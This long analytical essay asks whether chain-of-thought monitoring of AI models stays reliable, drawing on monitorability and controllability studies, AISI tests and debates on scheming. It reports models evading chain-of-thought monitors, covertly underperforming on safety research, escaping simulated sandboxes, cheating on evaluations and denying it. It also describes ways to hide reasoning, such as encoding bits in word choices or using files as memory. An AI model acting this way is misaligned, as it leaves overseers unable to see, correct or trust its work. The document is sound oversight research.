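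Developers also have commercial reasons to stop at a few loops. *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that computation used on each token leaves less for writing further tokens, so a user with a fixed budget wants a balance. Unlike extra loops, extra separate layers also add room for knowledge. These limits could change if developers find better ways to train looped models, and Pachocki's commitment doesn't bind other companies. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, telling Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and asking him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

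Such a standard would need a limit on depth, and researchers disagree widely about where to set it. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through readable words. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 per forward pass, so it could loop through its layers 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving objects that a depth limit is of little use unless it is very low, according to the complexity theorists he has consulted.

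The cups problem supports Irving. If a network combines shuffles in pairs, doubling its depth can increase the number of shuffles it handles from 1,000 to a million. But on a task where each step depends on the previous one, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps it can do.

Experiments with open models suggest an effect between these extremes. The LessWrong post cites research in which using 1.3 times as many layers doubled the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would raise the horizon about sixfold. The post's author, who worked on the research, has little confidence in the exact number and expects repeating layers to help less than adding separate ones.

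### Forecasts that assume a fixed depth

Sheffield and colleagues projected that the depth of ordinary Transformers would grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth would double over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, which matches the limit Pachocki gave. If his statement is accurate, Astra is no deeper than projected for a model without looping, and a single forward pass is still far shallower than a long written chain.

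Repeating layers makes forecasts for later models less reliable. If depth grows 22% a year, a tenfold increase would take almost 12 years. The looped network in the example achieves that increase by running its middle layers 19 times, which takes roughly ten times the computation per token. A company could decide to use that much computation within a single model generation, perhaps for only a few valuable tasks. A forecast that extrapolates from past depth should therefore assign a considerably higher probability to a sudden jump, even if its central estimate for the next year or two hardly changes.

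OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning also means that depth alone isn't enough to judge a model's no-CoT capability. The most useful test of Astra would measure that capability at several loop settings, including some higher than customers can choose. If the scores levelled off after three or four loops, Greenblatt's dial would matter much less. If they kept rising, the limit on hidden reasoning would depend mainly on how much OpenAI chose to spend.

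## Has written reasoning remained a reliable view of what models do?

A network's depth limits how much it can compute before each token, but doesn't determine whether the text that follows reflects the reasoning behind the model's behaviour. A model could write pages of working and leave out the consideration that decided its answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers set tasks where they already know what the model did and why, then check whether a second model, the monitor, can work this out from the chain of thought.

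### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of this kind, covering 24 environments. Some change one thing in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

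The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags every program scores zero because it clears no honest ones, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

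In almost every environment, the monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. One clear exception was a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, where the reasoning revealed very little. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, though OpenAI had reasons to expect a worse result. A length limit rewards a model for reasoning less, and training can steer a model away from lines of thought that tend to end in low scores, even if nobody grades the thoughts. The result is reassuring about these two runs at 2025 scale, but OpenAI warned that much larger runs might damage monitorability.

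Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, revealed more than its original chain of thought alone and took little extra compute. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly. The monitor gained less from the model's reply alone than from the reply and the new reasoning behind it, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls these results preliminary.

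### The monitorability tax

The study's experiment on model size bears most directly on the argument about forward passes. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, making them deeper and wider as compute grew. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, so it could compare a large model using little reasoning with a small model that used more to reach the same average score.

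At equal capability, the small model was generally easier to monitor. This fits OpenAI's expectation that larger networks do more of their reasoning internally. The opposite result was plausible, because small models may be worse at using a chain of thought.

OpenAI calls the small model's extra computation the monitorability tax. Suppose a model a tenth of the size needs 20 times as many tokens to match a larger one. Each token costs roughly a tenth as much, so the small model uses about twice the computation, and the monitor gets 20 times as much text. (OpenAI also applies the term to a loss of capability. A developer with that much computation to spend could have let the large model think for longer instead, and would have got a slightly better score and a less monitorable model.)

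OpenAI trained each model only once, so it can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. This may be why the "medium" model was well off the trend. The capability tests covered the same fields as the training, so the tradeoff may be different on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also didn't account for users' waiting time, which would grow with the length of the reasoning.

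Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the source of a model's capability matters for oversight. It supports a comparison between two ways of building an equally capable model, but it doesn't show whether the models companies build will stay monitorable, because those models keep getting larger and better trained at the same time.

### Can models control what they write?

A long chain of thought is less useful for monitoring if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* summarises a March 2026 study that measured this ability, called CoT controllability, on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning.

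No current frontier model in the study followed these instructions more than 15.4% of the time. (The Decoder gives a higher figure, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI may no longer have counted as current because it dates from early 2025.) The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then continued to do so. They followed instructions about their final answers far more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

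Larger open-weight models had more control, but the gains shrank with size, and control fell when models reasoned for longer. The tenfold drop during reinforcement learning occurred in one model, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 trained on mathematics. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. OpenAI said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and promised to report controllability for each new frontier model.

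Six months later the scores were no longer low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these figures for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These three figures are comparable with one another, but not with the March range. The March scores weren't restricted to one length, and the full suite includes programming and tool-use tasks. The September scores come only from three collections of exam-style questions. OpenAI found that results on those questions correlate strongly with those on the full suite, but correlated tests can still give very different percentages.

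Length matters even more, because a longer text gives a model more chances to slip. OpenAI had reported 0.3% control for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens of English, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%, which was measured on shorter texts. But length can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 was still close to zero in the same shorter band as Astra.

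Even within one band, the models may be reasoning about different problems. Astra tends to write less, so a problem that takes it 1,000 tokens may be harder than one that takes GPT-5.5 the same number. Some of GPT-5.5's text is also about the instruction rather than the problem. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the rise appeared in all three collections and for all eight types of instruction.

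Two samples in the system card show how different these forms of control are. In the first, Astra was told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It did so, and its text still contained every step of the calculation, so a monitor could easily follow it. In the second, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the name of a historical official. It described a quiet room with a mug on a desk and then gave the right name.

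The second sample is more worrying because the text contained nothing about the answer. But recalling a name takes few steps and doesn't require a chain of thought. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. If that holds, the rise in controllability mainly makes it harder to monitor tasks a model can already do without writing out its reasoning.

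### Astra's drop in monitorability

OpenAI also ran its December tests on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor did worse with Astra's chain of thought than with Sol's at most lengths, although the gap narrowed as the chains grew longer. It also did worse on Astra when it was given everything, including the actions. It did somewhat better on Astra when it was given the actions alone, but OpenAI traced part of that advantage to flaws in the tests.

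Most of the loss came from missing text. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than Sol, left out or weakened evidence the monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. At the medium effort setting, where the chains differed greatly in length, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference in scores disappeared.

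In two environments, the gap remained even for long chains of reasoning. One of them adds a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on independent medical grounds. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed an influence that Astra went on to mention to the user.

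OpenAI then tested Astra by instructing it to do something forbidden and hide it. Astra evaded detection substantially more often than Sol when monitors read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that could also see the actions caught almost all attempts. Astra could also deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. This is harder to catch from actions because a deliberately poor result looks like a genuine failure.

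These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI's other evaluations found it less likely than Sol to break rules unprompted, and a model that rarely misbehaves is safer even if its misbehaviour is harder to see. But much of the evidence that Astra rarely misbehaves comes from reading its chains of thought. For example, OpenAI used them to judge misalignment in its simulation of internal programming work, where Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. That comparison is a little weaker if Astra writes down less of what would be flagged.

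OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the change by grading Astra's chains of thought directly. It is also confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. If that's right, recurrent depth didn't cause the rise. But OpenAI doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of Astra's greater ability to work without any reasoning text. Unlike in earlier models, controllability in Astra rose during reinforcement learning, which fits OpenAI's later November study.

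In the system card, OpenAI commits not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to check alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks later. According to its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

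In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. It then tracked those foundations in the models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese technology site ifeng Tech reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before Astra managed problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is far larger than the earlier trend would predict. Greenblatt had found that the length of problems models could solve this way doubled every nine months. At that rate,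 going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years.

OpenAI's own tests support this. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room to write out the steps in the answer. This matters more for monitoring than how well a model follows unusual instructions about its text, because a monitor can't read steps the model didn't write down.

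AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models would leave content out without being told to.

In tests described in the report, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning, so the results have little to do with chains of thought. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, without naming its developer, reached 32%.

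The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Mythos got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Correcting the figures for earlier models in the same way would require their refusal rates. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. The test shows that monitoring actions alone is becoming less effective, at least in easy settings, which gives developers more reason to want a chain of thought they can trust.

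Google DeepMind has also reported that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to ifeng Tech. Two developers and a government tester have reported similar findings, so the decline is unlikely to be an artifact of OpenAI's tests. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

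### Misbehaviour with no reasoning to read

Most of these tests tell the model to hide something. Two other findings concern behaviour that nobody requested.

In July 2026, AISI reported that five leading models, tested over 475 runs each, had all cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and some wrote hardly anything before the step that AISI flagged. When asked afterwards, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

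The models didn't necessarily reason in secret. A model that takes the first shortcut it finds has little to deliberate about, and AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. But whether a model leaves its intention out of the text or never forms one, a monitor reading that text has no stated intention to flag.

In the other case, OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra, when given safety research, was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their follow-up test, which used matched programming tasks that differed only in whether the prompt framed them as safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. In most of the sessions where researchers first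 saw the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it as misalignment.

The reasoning did contain hints, usually a brief ethical doubt about the task. Marcus Williams, who describes the experiments, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats such tasks as dubious but avoids openly refusing them. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Reading the reasoning had not alerted OpenAI to the underperformance, which it found by comparing results across tasks.

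### Is the text itself becoming harder to read?

Written reasoning can also become useless to a monitor if nobody can understand it any more. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early example. The evidence that frontier models' reasoning is becoming unintelligible is weaker than the evidence that they are writing less of it.

The reasoning samples OpenAI published from GPT-5.5 are repetitive and leave out articles and subjects, but a reader can still tell what the model is doing. Given the same physics problem, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its working to a single line of symbols. Both models were struggling with an unusual instruction, so the samples may not be typical of their ordinary reasoning.

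OpenAI did find Astra's wording somewhat less legible. On programming tasks that can't be done within the rules, Sol more often said outright that it was getting round a constraint, while Astra tended to describe the same sort of workaround as normal engineering. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but it still makes monitoring harder. A monitor has to judge whether an innocent-sounding description is accurate, and if it treats every such description as suspect, it will flag a lot of honest work.

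Training might repair some of this damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list several ways in which training can loosen the link between reasoning and behaviour, including compressing the chain of thought and penalising a model when a monitor catches it. Their remedy is an extra stage of training that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought $C$ and the output $Y$:

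$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the reasoning describes a quiet room and the output is a historical name, reading the reasoning doesn't help predict the output, so the mutual information is close to zero.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models with deliberately degraded chains of thought and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe behaviour in models that had not been degraded.

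However, the method puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid because models might learn to write reasoning that only looks right. High mutual information also doesn't guarantee readable text, since a private code could predict the output as well as plain English. Nor can more informative text restore steps that a model no longer needs to write, so the extra training would have to make a model like Astra write down reasoning it could leave out.

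## Does reliance on written reasoning delay hidden scheming?

GPT-6 Astra writes down less of what a monitor needs than earlier models did, but it still works through hard problems in text. The optimistic argument about reasoning models assumes that harmful schemes are also hard enough to require written reasoning, and so will stay visible for longer. This argument is easily confused with the claims that training is unlikely to produce a schemer and that a monitor would catch one, but both of those could be true even if reliance on written reasoning did not delay hidden scheming.

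### The cost of scheming in a single pass

The idea that scheming takes extra computation is older than reasoning models. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word for a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Unlike an honest model, it has to work out that good performance now serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape human control. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, say by putting hidden weaknesses into code, it has to plan the sabotage and keep its excuses consistent.

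Carlsmith estimates this with an imaginary network of 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, and the model can't start on its real task until it has finished them, scheming uses 0.1% of the available steps. But scheming could also save parameters. So many long-term goals give a reason to scheme that training can settle on one that takes few parameters to encode, which he thinks saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. On these figures, training should slightly favor models that don't scheme.

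The comparison is loose because one percentage measures computation and the other measures parameters, and Carlsmith himself calls it hazy. It also doesn't clearly apply to a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or can remember its decision instead of making it again on every pass. Both effects might be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices, such as when developers stop training. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human model that understands its own situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

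His numbers are also a problem for the argument being tested, which assumes that a forward pass has too few steps for scheming. If a pass has 10,000 steps, a ten-step decision fits easily. But an inference is much bigger than one of a network's arithmetic steps. At the start of 2026, no model could reliably chain even four known facts in a single pass, so ten dependent inferences were probably out of reach then, though Astra's results suggest that the limit can change quickly.

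### When thinking longer is free

A reasoning model can get more steps by writing more. DeepSeek didn't reward R1-Zero for being brief, so 100 tokens of scheming at the start of a 9,000-token solution would not have lowered its reward, even though that is about ten times the share of computation in Carlsmith's example.

In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Fabien Roger proposes an experiment that starts R1-Zero's training from a model that already writes a short scheming passage before each solution. He is 75% confident that a similar amount of training would leave the passage in place, even with a mild length penalty. His reason is that the training method tries too few alternatives to reveal that the model would do slightly better without the passage.

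So reasoning training weakened one reason to expect training to select against schemers. Roger nevertheless became less worried, because he sees no scheming in R1's reasoning during ordinary training, even though R1 knows a lot about AI training, can reason about consequences, has room to think about a takeover and sometimes cheats. He also sees none in the reasoning of R1-Zero, which was not trained to make its text look harmless.

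Much of his explanation concerns pretraining. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, whereas the base model's weights take up terabytes. Reinforcement learning therefore hasn't moved the written steps far from how a person would tackle a problem, and people who work hard on a mathematics problem very rarely do so as part of a secret plan to gain power.

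The computation inside a forward pass may be nothing like human thought. Roger doesn't think this weakens his conclusion much, because powerful scheming probably takes more sequential steps than one pass contains. The model would have to put its plan into words several times while working it out, and each time pretraining would pull it back towards ordinary human reasoning.

He gives two further reasons. First, the model uses the same weights for its short answers and its long reasoning, so training it to be pleasant in one should affect the other. Second, most reinforcement learning improves a model at its task without making it more inclined to scheme. R1 was probably trying as hard as it could after 10 of its 10,000 training steps, and spent the rest learning which mathematical methods work. A model that tried to guess how its developers would grade it would often guess wrong, so it would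 usually do better to work on the problem.

Because of these considerations, Roger lowered his estimate from about 25% to about 15% for the chance of scheming in the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold. The 15% allows for precautions developers might take. He still considers it high, and he supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

His ten-point reduction applies to the chance that a schemer appears at all. It doesn't imply that a schemer that did appear would need longer to learn to hide. The reduction also depends partly on models continuing to reason in steps shaped by human text, and recurrent designs could change that.

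### Models that reason about their graders

A commenter who had worked on a study of training against scheming replied that, in many different environments, an experimental model from that study tried "really explicitly, at length" to guess what its reward looked like. This reasoning increased during training for capabilities, and the text became harder to read. The commenter argued that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goal yet, and that developers are working hard to train models on longer tasks.

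Roger answered that the examples came from environments whose prompts pointed towards rule-breaking, and he narrowed his claim to regular training environments. The commenter replied that in one test nobody had given the model a goal or a role, and it had only found a document saying that scoring too well would block its deployment and lead to the removal of some of its abilities. Roger accepted such cases as among the strongest evidence for scheming but expected less deception when the option was less obvious. He was also unsure about OpenAI's o3, because the word "watchers" often appears in its reasoning, even on science questions.

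The exchange weakens the claim that reasoning models think little about their graders. It does less to weaken the claim that they write such thoughts down, since the researchers found this behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Illegible text is the more serious problem. Roger was 70% confident that three older models could follow the topic of at least 99% of the chains of thought written by ordinary Transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. The commenter objected that knowing the topic isn't enough. A model assigned to alignment research will write about alignment research whether or not it is sabotaging the work.

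### Having to write and tending to write

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or merely because it usually does. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Two of the paper's contributors, Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, later disagreed publicly about Astra, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

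Because a Transformer's depth is limited, it has to use its chain of thought as working memory on a long enough task, and people can normally understand what it writes there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which sufficiently difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. The argument for delay relies on this necessity rather than on a propensity to reason in writing, because a change in training can remove the propensity, however deep the network is.

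Most of the encouraging examples don't show whether models write out their plans because they need to or out of habit. Models that cheated or sabotaged a task have often written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" first, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this the models needed to write. Deciding to hack a test doesn't require a long calculation, so at least some of this writing was probably habit.

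The distinction also affects how much comfort we can take from clean reasoning. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a model is a schemer, and that a schemer would leave some trace in its text 90% of the time. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.1}{0.15 \times 0.1 + 0.85} \approx 1.7\%$$

If a schemer would leave a trace only 30% of the time, finding none in the same search lowers the chance that the model is scheming only to 11%, assuming honest models never leave such traces. Roger's evidence from R1 is therefore stronger than a similar lack of traces would be from Astra, which leaves more out of its written reasoning.

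Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms need difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company. But they treat this as an open question. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally. And as people trust models with more important work, a short, simple action could do more damage.

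### Habits that need no deliberation

Carlsmith notes that a scheming model could store the conclusion "do well in training" and act on it from then on, without reasoning its way to good behaviour each time. A monitor would then see good behaviour and no reasoning about why. The model might not even have to work out the conclusion, because the idea is in its training data. GPT-4 could already explain deceptive alignment, another name for scheming, in 2023.

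Carlsmith also says that once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour, training might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. The model would still perform well, but it would no longer be scheming.

A fixed habit is also much better suited to waiting than to choosing when to act. A schemer has to judge whether an opportunity to escape is real or a trap. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a state where the police constantly try to trick people into attempting one. The schemer's developers may improve their defences if it waits too long, and if it spends too much effort checking for traps, its ordinary work suffers and training corrects it.

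Models may still be able to do some of that checking without writing it down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason before answering. They found that GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. They think three minutes might be enough to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to decide to game training or collude with other copies of the model.

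Harm that doesn't depend on timing is the harder case. Astra covertly underperformed on safety research, a behavior Mowshowitz notes was new with that model. The underperformance may not have been strategic, but a habit like that could slow safety work for months without any plan. The objection from learned habits is therefore strong for slow, diffuse harm but weaker for an escape, which has to succeed once in unfamiliar conditions.

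### Small steps across many passes

A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 forward passes, and each can do a little reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. If these bits of reasoning could build on one another, the limit on how much reasoning fits in a single pass wouldn't matter.

An ordinary Transformer mostly can't develop a long plan without writing out the steps, because only a written token can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* also provides some evidence that models don't begin with a complete plan. On most tasks, a model's internal state at the start didn't reliably predict the length of its reasoning. On the two tasks where it did, the length of the reasoning followed from the length of the question. Length is a crude sign of planning, though, since a model could represent a goal at the start without representing how many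 tokens it will take to reach it.

The written tokens could themselves carry a hidden message. If a model can choose between two equally natural words once every 20 tokens, each choice carries one bit, so a chain of 10,000 tokens could hold 500 bits, or about 60 characters of plain text. That is enough for a short note that each later pass could read and extend. Ward and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason their measurements give only a lower limit on hidden reasoning. But the model would have to learn such a code and use it without spoiling its visible work, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

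A simpler way around the limit is to use the outside world as memory. An agent that edits a file can look at the file on its next pass and decide what to do next, without writing down a plan. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted entirely of commands to tools, with no chain of thought. A monitor could read a complete record of the model's actions in those runs, but had to infer their purpose.

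Designs that pass a hidden state from one token to the next would remove the limit altogether, so the answer to this objection applies only to ordinary Transformers and models that repeat their layers a few times before each token.

### Plans that look like ordinary work

Even when a model has to reason at length in writing, it may not have to write down the part that reveals its scheming. For example, an agent that wants to weaken a company's monitoring software has to understand the code, find a change that passes the tests and check that nothing else breaks. That could take thousands of tokens, but nearly all of them would look the same if the agent were making an honest repair. Only the thought that the change will let something through later would reveal the agent's intent, and that thought is a single inference.

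This is a serious problem for the argument, because the length of a plan is a poor guide to the length of the part that reveals the scheming. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought might contain only innocent reasoning even on hard tasks.

A monitor can still check whether the written reasoning makes sense for the task. An agent with an honest assignment has no reason to study which files the monitor reads, and a plan to get round several defences will involve many such choices. The model would need a false explanation for each one, and the explanations would have to be consistent. The low controllability that OpenAI measured in March 2026 was another reason to doubt that models could do this, but Astra's scores have weakened that reason. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British test in which a monitor missed 19% of violations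 when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose that models can do the equivalent of 1 minute of human thought without writing, that this doubles every 12 months, and that a harmful scheme takes 32 minutes. If $u$ is the starting level, $U$ the threshold and $d$ the doubling time, models reach the threshold at

$$t_{\text{hidden}} = d \log_2 \frac{U}{u}$$

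Going from 1 minute to 32 takes five doublings, or 60 months. If unwritten reasoning doubles every 6 months, it takes 30.

Now suppose that models would become capable of serious harm at month 48 without reasoning training and at month 24 with it. Hidden, harmful scheming requires both this capability and the ability to plan without text, so it becomes possible at the later of the dates when models gain each one. In the table, the visible period is the time during which a model could do serious harm but would have to plan in text.

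| Doubling time | Serious harm possible | Unwritten scheming possible | Visible period | Hidden, harmful scheming possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 48 | Month 60 | 12 months | Month 60 |
| 12 months | Month 24 | Month 60 | 36 months | Month 60 |
| 6 months | Month 48 | Month 30 | None | Month 48 |
| 6 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | Month 30 |

With the slower doubling time, written reasoning lengthens the visible period from 12 months to 36, but only because danger arrives sooner. Hidden scheming becomes possible at month 60 with or without written reasoning.

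With the faster doubling time, written reasoning creates a 6-month period in which harmful scheming is visible, but it also brings hidden, harmful scheming forward by 18 months. If unwritten reasoning improves at the same rate with or without written reasoning, making models dangerous sooner can never delay the date of hidden, harmful scheming (last column).

The longer visible period still has some value because it gives researchers more time to study dangerous models while they can read the reasoning. They may catch a scheme that convinces governments or companies to act. But everyone has 24 months to prepare for the first dangerous model instead of 48.

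Reasoning training would delay hidden scheming only if it slowed the growth of unwritten reasoning, which it could do by drawing money and researchers away from larger base models. If this lengthened the doubling time of unwritten reasoning from 9 months to 12, unwritten reasoning would reach the threshold at month 60 instead of month 45. OpenAI may have had a similar slowdown between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when its base models barely improved at predicting text. That period has ended, and reasoning models may now speed up work on base models. According to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

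### What would change the inputs

Published measurements can replace two of the invented numbers. Ward and colleagues estimate that the time horizon for unwritten reasoning doubles every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR's original doubling time for tasks with written reasoning was about half as long. Growth from GPT-5.5's three minutes to 32 minutes would take 3.4 doublings, or about three and a half years at Ward's rate. The confidence interval gives a range of about one and a half to six and a half years. Growth from Claude Opus 4.5's 3.5 minutes to 32 would take about 29 months at Greenblatt's nine-month doubling time for mathematics.

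A jump in the starting level would matter as much as a faster trend. AISI found a rise from 6 minutes to about 40 with Astra on contest mathematics, which equals 2.7 doublings. A jump of that size would move the hypothetical date from month 60 to about month 27. Tests of the next few models would show whether Astra was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend. A large drop in base-model perplexity or a major change of architecture would be an early warning, given what Pachocki and colleagues found.

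Astra's 40 minutes already exceed the assumed threshold of 32. This doesn't show that Astra can scheme without writing, because minutes of contest mathematics may not be equivalent to minutes of planning against an opponent. The threshold is the weakest input in the forecast. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for ways to test which dangerous capabilities models have without a chain of thought. Developers could give models sabotage and escape tasks in a simulation, block all reasoning before each action, and record which tasks they complete unnoticed. If models often succeeded at tasks that take a person five minutes to plan, the threshold would be much too high.

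Requiring reliability would instead lengthen the delay. These time horizons describe tasks that a model completes half the time, and a monitor will soon catch a schemer that fails that often. On the curve that METR and Greenblatt use, with its slope β set to 1, a model needs a horizon of 288 minutes to complete a 32-minute task 90% of the time. Reaching that horizon from 1 minute takes 8.2 doublings, or about 98 months, compared with 60 months for 50% reliability.

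The date when models become capable of serious harm depends on their results in tests that let them reason for as long as is useful. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. If that rating counts as a capability for serious harm, the date has already passed. Further progress in written reasoning could then no longer lengthen the visible period by making models dangerous sooner, and the time left would depend only on how fast unwritten reasoning improves.

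The table also rests on the assumption that a monitor can use whatever a model has to write. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes easy-to-compute scores for two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer). If either score fell sharply on tasks that models can't do without writing, the visible period would stop being useful for monitoring before unwritten reasoning reached any threshold. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer who sees monitorability fall during training could go back to an earlier version of the model.
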